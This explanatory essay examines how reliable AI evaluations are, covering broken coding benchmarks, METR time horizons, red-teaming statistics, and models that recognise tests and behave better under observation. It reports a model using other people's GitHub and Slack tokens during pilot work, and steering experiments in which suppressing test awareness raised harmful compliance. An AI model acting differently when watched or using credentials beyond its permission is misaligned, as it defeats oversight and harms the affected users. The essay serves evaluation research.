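OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. Pro's tasks are longer but also come from the history of software projects. OpenAI had run its contamination test on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI did not report a comparable review of Pro's grading.

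The next day an outside programmer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, made with help from Claude, and begged developers not to switch. The most common flaw was overly lenient tests. In one task, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. In another, only a wrong answer could pass, because the original developers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied tests that predated the fix. Someone else examined the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

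OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on July 8, 2026. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

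The best score on those 731 tasks had meanwhile climbed in eight months from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent, or 587 tasks. By the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. By the engineers' count it must have passed at least 105. The share of broken tasks therefore doesn't set a ceiling on scores. Some of those passes probably came from lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That is fewer than 105, so other passes may have come from good guesses, memorized details or flaws milder than the label "broken" suggests.

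The outside audit and OpenAI's both found Pro unreliable but differed on which flaw was most common. The agents in OpenAI's review found low test coverage in only 4.1 percent of tasks. OpenAI's process relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may have made strict tests easier to spot than lenient ones. The disagreement matters because strict tests understate models' ability, while lenient tests overstate it.

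When OpenAI switched from Verified to Pro in February, it had closely examined only Verified's grading. At least 16 percent of Verified's tasks were flawed, but Pro turned out to have around 30 percent, so its grading was probably worse. Pro was less contaminated, which might have been enough to justify the switch. But a count of known flaws is a poor basis for choosing between two tools unless someone has searched both equally hard.

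OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It had already cited GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. This avoids copied tests and public answers but takes far more labor. But checking has become easier because AI agents can now inspect thousands of tests and attempted solutions.

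### How common such defects are

SWE-bench received unusual scrutiny, so its known flaws may reflect that scrutiny more than unusually poor quality. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of these aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only 16 percent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. The review examined construct validity and statistics rather than counting broken tasks. The missing uncertainty estimates matter most when the leading models are only a point or two apart.

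MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went through the same cycle earlier. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, which makes a score much above 93 percent impossible without cheating. These errors hardly mattered in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to its practical limit that the remaining differences between them could be chance.

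### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, designed a measure that has no maximum score. It orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is about four minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These are the times that people need, and the models usually work several times faster.

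METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

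$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the fraction is 1/2, as the definition requires. For Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is roughly 0.6. On this curve, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes and a 37 percent chance on tasks of 30 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had none that the model was almost certain to fail.

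To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples its data at random and refits the curve each time. It samples task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

### Why the lower bound survived

The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it because successes on long tasks rule out short time horizons, but only failures can rule out long ones. As a simplified example, set $\beta = 1$, so that $p = h/(h+t)$, and suppose a model solves ten out of ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. If its time horizon were 5 hours, it would have a 24 percent chance of solving each task and less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving all ten. The chance of solving all ten would be 39 percent with a horizon of 160 hours and 91 percent with 1,600 hours. It would keep rising with longer horizons,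 so these results set no upper limit.

METR's set included 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few informative tasks, each one has a large effect on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

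The choice of curve matters too, as METR found in March 2026 when it reexamined its method. A term in the fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR also changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve decline more slowly, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. More tasks beyond 30 hours would have constrained that end of the curve and reduced the influence of the easy tasks.

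METR also checked for contamination. Excluding the 34 tasks that have public descriptions lowers the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to about 7 hours. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, so METR suspects that the model is good at tasks of that type. Most of these alternative analyses gave lower estimates, but nearly all stayed above 5 hours.

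The lower bound was enough to change some people's minds. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered that forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she thought a model that can often complete tasks of a day or more is impressive whether its horizon is 8 hours or 60.

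The upper bound matters for showing that a model is not yet dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections once models reach certain levels of ability, and the company had used tests to show that earlier models fell short of one such level. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its researchers on whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. They may have been right, but the survey replaced a measurement with the judgment of the developer's own staff.

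In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A measurement above 16 hours still showed that a model could handle long tasks, but nobody could use it to say how long or to rank two such models.

### METR's longer tasks

The obvious fix is to add harder tasks. METR did this in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer willing to spend a month on it. By the time enough people have finished, newer models may be able to solve the task.

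METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon continues to double roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR has regained some of its range by accepting more uncertainty about each task. In its earlier analysis, about four in five of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, which suggests how large that uncertainty is.

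Errors of that size do less damage to the trend than to any single reading. If every human time is too long by the same factor $k$, then every horizon is too long by $k$ as well, and the number of doublings between two models does not change:

$$\log_2\frac{k h_2}{k h_1} = \log_2\frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time did not change by more than 10 percent in any of the variations. An error that grows with task length would also distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could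 not test this without more data from METR.

Some doublings can also require a larger gain in ability than others, even when the doubling time is constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR had assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line. They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they recommend rechecking the relation between human time and difficulty whenever longer tasks are added.

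More long tasks of the same kind would still leave out much of what people do at work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. METR has found that models do considerably worse when people judge the quality of the whole result, so its November update included a few tasks that require judgment. One asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though those from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, he reports, every model had been clearly below the standard. With so few of these tasks, METR can't say how quickly models are approaching that standard.

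## What red-teaming shows when it finds nothing

When Claude Opus 4.6 solved very long tasks, METR could rule out a short time horizon but not an extremely long one. Red-teaming results are similarly lopsided. If a tester gets a model to give dangerous help and a second person confirms it, the model can give that help, even if the rest of the test was badly designed. A week of failed attempts could mean that the model is safe or that the tester looked in the wrong places. Deciding between these requires some idea of how likely the tester was to get dangerous help if the model could give it.

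### The rule of three

The simplest model of a search treats every test as an independent trial with the same probability $p$ of failure. The probability that $n$ trials all come out clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

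The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1 percent. A model that fails at that rate will fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses | Chance that a model failing once in 10,000 uses passes |
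|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 57,000 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | almost zero |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on it should change someone's mind. Getting 520 clean responses shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size can therefore support claims about common harms but not about rare ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion clean runs.

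Kaur adds that, at the 1 percent rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true of claims about rates. The 1 percent rate predicts about five failures in 520 trials, so even a result with one failure favors the lower rate. But one failure still refutes the claim that the model never produces the harm.

### What counts as a trial

The rule of three gives a bound that is too low if the trials are not independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes an agent that never broke one rule in 456 runs. Counting every run as a trial gives a bound of 0.66 percent. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, and an agent that obeys a rule once on a task will probably obey it again on the same task. Counting every task as a trial gives a bound of 2.6 percent.

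The bound also fails if testers keep going until they get the result they want. Suppose a model fails 0.1 percent of the time, and its developer runs 3,000 trials, patches any failures and repeats the test. If the patches don't work, each round still has a 5 percent chance of finding no failures, and the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 40 percent. The bound also rises if the judge misses failures. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so missing half doubles the bound.

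*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen so far. It covers only new kinds because developers can fix or prepare for the ones they know. The bound remains valid even if developers check it after every trial and stop when it is low enough, and it can also be used when testing has found failures.

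Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. They acknowledge that it ignores how much harm a failure does. No sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to sample could do unlimited damage.

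### Drawing trials from the conditions of use

A clean test bounds the failure rate only for the sort of input it contained. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \leq B\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

With $B = 10$, 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate in use at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the test leaves out some inputs, no such $B$ exists, and the clean result alone gives no bound for real use.

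Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A test of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. A comparison with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

OpenAI has tried drawing its trials from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted misbehavior in 20 categories and compared the rates with those after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the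 browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

They also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in 0.003 percent or more of conversations, and their audit of real traffic found none. By the rule of three, establishing a bound that low takes about 100,000 conversations free of new misbehavior and an audit that misses nothing. The evidence that the audit can spot new misbehavior is thin, because it rests on one fairly common case detected in retrospect. However good the audit, a simulation will probably miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in ten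 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### An adversary who adapts

Even a perfect sample of ordinary use reveals little about how a model will hold up against somebody trying to make it fail. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, but always fails on that prompt. A test of 3,000 random prompts will come out clean 97 percent of the time, and ten million ordinary uses will produce about 100 failures. An attacker who finds the prompt can make the model fail every time. The rule of three doesn't apply here because the attacker chooses inputs for the very reason that they fail. Defenses judged strong against fixed attacks have failed against attacks adapted to them.

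Red-teamers can adapt too, but this changes what counts as a trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred. What matters then is how often the whole campaign would succeed against an unsafe model ($q_1$) and against an acceptable one ($q_0$). After a campaign that finds nothing,

$$\text{new odds that the model is unsafe} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

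Suppose a campaign succeeds against unsafe models with probability $q_1 = 0.9$ and against safe models with probability $q_0 = 0.1$. One failed campaign then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 50 percent to 10 percent. If $q_0$ is 0.85, the chance falls only to 40 percent. These illustrative values show why one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts, and why a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough.

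To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the problem. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A planted problem may be easier to find than a natural one, in which case the estimate of $q_1$ would be too high and a failed search would look more reassuring than it should.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

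If a failure is much rarer than one in $n$, then $n$ trials will nearly always contain none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that such a test can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Researchers can estimate such probabilities better by using more information from each trial than whether it passed or failed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model that refuses a request may still have a small probability of complying. They measure this probability for each query in a test and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions

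$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test and extend to larger $n$. For example, if one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved. The line then predicts $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. All 1,000 tested queries might have produced refusals, yet the forecast would warn of trouble at a larger scale.

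In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to predict the highest probability of one particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They measured a single answer to save computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword, the new method's average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

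Errors of this size are acceptable in a warning but not in a certificate of safety. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody adapts them to the model. The researchers checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to work at larger scales, but a model in public use may receive billions of queries.

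Another approach makes failures more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 for a given query. Ordinary sampling would find no failures in 500 replies about 95 percent of the time.

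### When attack success rates can be compared

When red-teamers do find failures, the attack success rate they report can depend heavily on the number of attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. They examined a study that reported 89 percent for a new method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method could choose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

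$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, 83 percent of unaltered requests succeeded when each was tried 50 times. An earlier study reported 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the best method's apparent strength.

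Giving both methods the same number of attempts makes a comparison fairer, but the winner may depend on the number chosen. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one method trailed another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They convert a success rate $A_n$ after $n$ attempts into a forecast for a larger number $N$:

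$$A_N \approx 1 - (1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ reflects how the chance of success varies from one request to another. If 80 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90 percent. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, such forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler estimate was off by 12.04 points, partly because it counted any request that had failed 100 times as one that would never succeed. The exponent applies only to the kind of requests, the attack and the judge it was fitted on.

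The requests can also undermine a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that the model answers acceptable questions.

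Uneven judge error also distorts these comparisons, just as it made Gemma look worse than Qwen above. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, but the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent, even though the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both.

A ranking of two systems can still be valid despite this critique if both were tested with the same requests and number of attempts, and the judge made similar errors on both. A ranking assembled from separate papers usually isn't valid. Individual failures that someone has confirmed remain valid either way.

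### The charge of theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Claude 2. All six found harmful behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. Public reports often left out how developers had fixed the problems, and examples of the findings were public for only three of the six exercises. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater."

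Their criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. They also found that red-teaming in every case revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they recommend using it alongside other evaluations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, accepts that some skepticism is healthy but defends red-teaming as a way to imitate real attacks on whole products, which benchmarks of a model alone don't do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise considers red-teaming part of the solution, but only a small part of the tools developers need.

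The fact that no exercise stopped a release is weak evidence that red-teaming is theater, because a developer has good reason to release a model after finding and fixing a problem. The missing details about repairs are more damaging, since outsiders can't tell whether the fixes worked. The charge of theater succeeds against a company that says its model is safe because a red team tested it, but it doesn't refute the claim that the red team found particular faults.

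The claim that the company has fixed those faults is separate and fairly easy to test. Repeating the original attack shows only that that one example no longer works. If 300 new, independent variations also fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, on the success rate of variations of that kind.

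## Tests that the model recognises as tests

The bounds for a clean red-teaming result assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If drivers slow down for speed cameras, a thousand photographs of them keeping to the limit don't show how fast they drive on other roads. Language models can also recognise that they are in a test. This is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it in its output.

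Most of the errors described so far come from the tool itself. A benchmark with 82 broken tasks has the same broken tasks whichever model attempts it. A judge's error rates can vary between models, but comparing its verdicts with human labels shows by how much. With evaluation awareness, the error depends on whether the model recognises the test and how it then behaves. Labels can't be used to measure this error, because they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. The error may also be largest for the most dangerous models, because stronger models tend to be better at spotting tests, and a model with goals that its developer would reject has the most reason to behave well under observation.

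### How recognition widens the range

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs, recognizes 300 of them as tests, and behaves well in all 300. It misbehaves in 14 of the other 700, so the observed rate of misbehavior is 1.4 percent. If the same 1,000 situations came up in real use with no signs of a test, the model might still behave well in those 300, for a total of 14 failures, or it might misbehave in all 300, for a total of 314. The rate in real use could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 31.4 percent.

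In general, if a model recognizes $r$ of $n$ runs, behaves well in all of those and misbehaves in $m$ of the rest, then

$$\frac{m}{n} \;\leq\; p_{\text{use}} \;\leq\; \frac{m+r}{n}.$$

The width of this range is $r/n$, the share of runs that the model recognized as tests. Running more tests reduces the ordinary sampling error, which the formula leaves out, but 100,000 runs with the same proportions would give the same range. The table shows how the range widens as recognition increases, for a model that misbehaves in 2 percent of the runs it doesn't recognize.

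| Runs recognized, out of 1,000 | Failures observed | Observed rate | Possible rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 1.9% | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| 300 | 14 | 1.4% | 1.4% to 31.4% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% to 90.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 100% |

The observed rate improves from row to row but becomes weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use. In the last row, even a perfect score provides no evidence of that behaviour.

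A tester who discards the 300 recognized runs and reports 14 failures out of 700, or 2 percent, is assuming that the model was equally inclined to misbehave in both groups. But scenarios that offer an obvious chance to do harm are probably easier to recognize as tests, so the discarded runs may be the ones that mattered most.

The range also depends on knowing which runs the model recognized. If it recognized another 200 without saying so, the upper end rises to 51.4 percent. The formula also assumes that recognition only improves behavior. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake might behave worse because it believes nobody could get hurt. That would not affect the lower end here, because all 14 failures happened in runs that the model took to be real.

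*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related limit for testers who see only a model's outputs. It concerns a model that behaves differently in some context that is rare in tests but common in use. The context might be, for example, good evidence that nobody is testing it. If each test has a probability $\varepsilon$ of containing this context, and there are at most $1/(6\varepsilon)$ tests, the chance that none of them contains it is at least five in six. Whatever method the testers use to estimate the harm in real use, there will be some model for which its average error is at least

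$$\frac{5}{24}\,\delta L,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of real use that contains the context and $L$ is the extra harm the model does there. If the context appears in 90 percent of real use and turns good behavior into certain failure, the error is at least 19 percentage points. For 1,000 tests, this applies whenever fewer than about one test in 6,000 contains the context. The paper's limit is far weaker for testers who adapt their inputs as they go, so a deliberate search for the context might still succeed.

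### What Apollo declined to conclude about Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for alignment risks, faced this problem before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports, in a summary that Apollo helped to write, that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but that the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. The summary adds that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6."

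Apollo therefore refused to count its clean result in the model's favor. It also did not treat the model's awareness of being tested as a sign of bad intentions, since a well-behaved model can notice a contrived scenario too.

Anthropic agreed that Apollo's testing was inconclusive, but judged from other evidence that the model's awareness of being tested was not preventing Anthropic from finding important problems. Its staff had used several versions of the model for real work before release and reported hundreds of observations. In one case, the model needed access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and used an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else. In another, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post from a user's account. Anthropic saw no signs of systemic deception. It also analyzed conversations from outside customers who had agreed to share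 them, reviewed training data and examined the model's activations.

Nobody staged the pilot work, so the model's good behavior there is less likely to be a performance. But ordinary work offers few chances for the gravest kinds of misconduct, which is why testers stage scenarios. Apollo's caution is compatible with Anthropic's confidence because Apollo was judging only its own tests, while Anthropic was judging a whole collection of evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, discussed below, also raised evaluation awareness as a concern.

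### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In three working days it found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research. Anthropic includes the institute's figures on awareness in the system card:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
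| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identified a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as its predecessors, but was better at identifying them when asked. Anthropic concluded that the model is good at telling tests from real use but not consistently forthright about it.

The range of possible sabotage rates depends heavily on the measure of test recognition. With no sabotage observed, the rate on these tasks could be from 0 to 2.3 percent if the model recognized only the tests it mentioned, or from 0 to 45.5 percent if it recognized as many as it could identify when asked. The 2.3 percent figure is probably too low. The 45.5 percent figure may be too high, because asking about tests prompts the model to look for signs it might otherwise have ignored.

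The same model often mentioned tests in Apollo's scenarios and seldom did in the institute's, so testers can't measure a model's awareness once and then correct for it. They have to measure it on each set of tests and compare it with real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a language model called Beam. On all but one of its sets of safety tests, Beam mentioned testing about as often as it did on prompts from deployment. The exception was a set of jailbreaks, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting one. The developers think such remarks may be useful. The report also warns that a model's not mentioning a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

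### Making tests harder to recognize

One response is to remove whatever gives the test away. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's attempt to do this. The team began with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model plays the user and invents the results whenever the tested model runs a command or opens a file. The invented results often looked fake, and the tools provided were sometimes suspiciously convenient. The team therefore built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by studying the requests it sends and the tools it uses.

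The researchers checked the imitation by summarizing tasks from records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, then running those tasks in the simulation. They showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Guessing would be right half the time. The best of the three models, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like than the original Petri 74 percent of the time.

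The imitation worked less well on the tests it was built for. These tests cast the model as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research, such as work to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. All the tested models judged these scenarios more test-like than real records, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking file, from test awareness that comes from the task. They had largely removed the first kind but not the second.

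One argument is that a model's awareness of being tested does less damage to the test when the task itself causes that awareness. If a company really gave the model that task, the model would be suspicious then too, so the test would still represent real use. This argument is good when the situation is rare and dramatic. It is weaker for work that a model does every day, because months of genuine files and messages could make the real task less suspicious than the imitation.

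Again the models committed no sabotage that a human reviewer could confirm. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 percent. Models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a mention does not always mean that the model believed it was being tested. GPT-5 never mentioned tests, but the team had no access to its reasoning.

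Petri can also rewind a conversation when the tested model's output shows suspicion that it is being tested, and try another approach. This may produce a more convincing scenario, or only one in which the suspicion goes unstated. Souly and colleagues think the second effect is small for now, and they report results both for all versions of a conversation and for the last one.

Improvements in realism also become less effective over time. The institute's later figures, 72 percent for Opus 4.5 and 80 percent for Opus 4.6, suggest that testers will have to keep improving their simulations as models get better at spotting them. Starting from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it simulated the deployment of new models, avoids some of this work but seldom produces the rare situations that worry safety researchers most.

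### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can try to change what the model represents about a test instead of changing the test itself. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's activations on contrasting statements, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one describing an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction associated with testing, then pushed the model's activations away from that direction during the tests. The push was about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, roughly the most they could apply without producing strange outputs. As a control, they used directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

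Only one of four directions related to testing had a clear effect. The model mentioned tests less, and its rate of misaligned behavior in automated audits rose moderately, above that of an unaltered Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperating with users or operators who wanted something harmful. Misbehavior stayed near zero in three staged scenarios about blackmail, framing somebody for a crime, and sabotaging research.

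Some of the model's good behavior in the audits therefore seems to have depended on its awareness of being tested, and Anthropic accepts that the model may help with misuse more often in real use than its tests suggest. But Anthropic also says that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, including with real users. If so, the researchers switched off a safeguard, and the rate they measured overstates how often the model helps with misuse in normal use.

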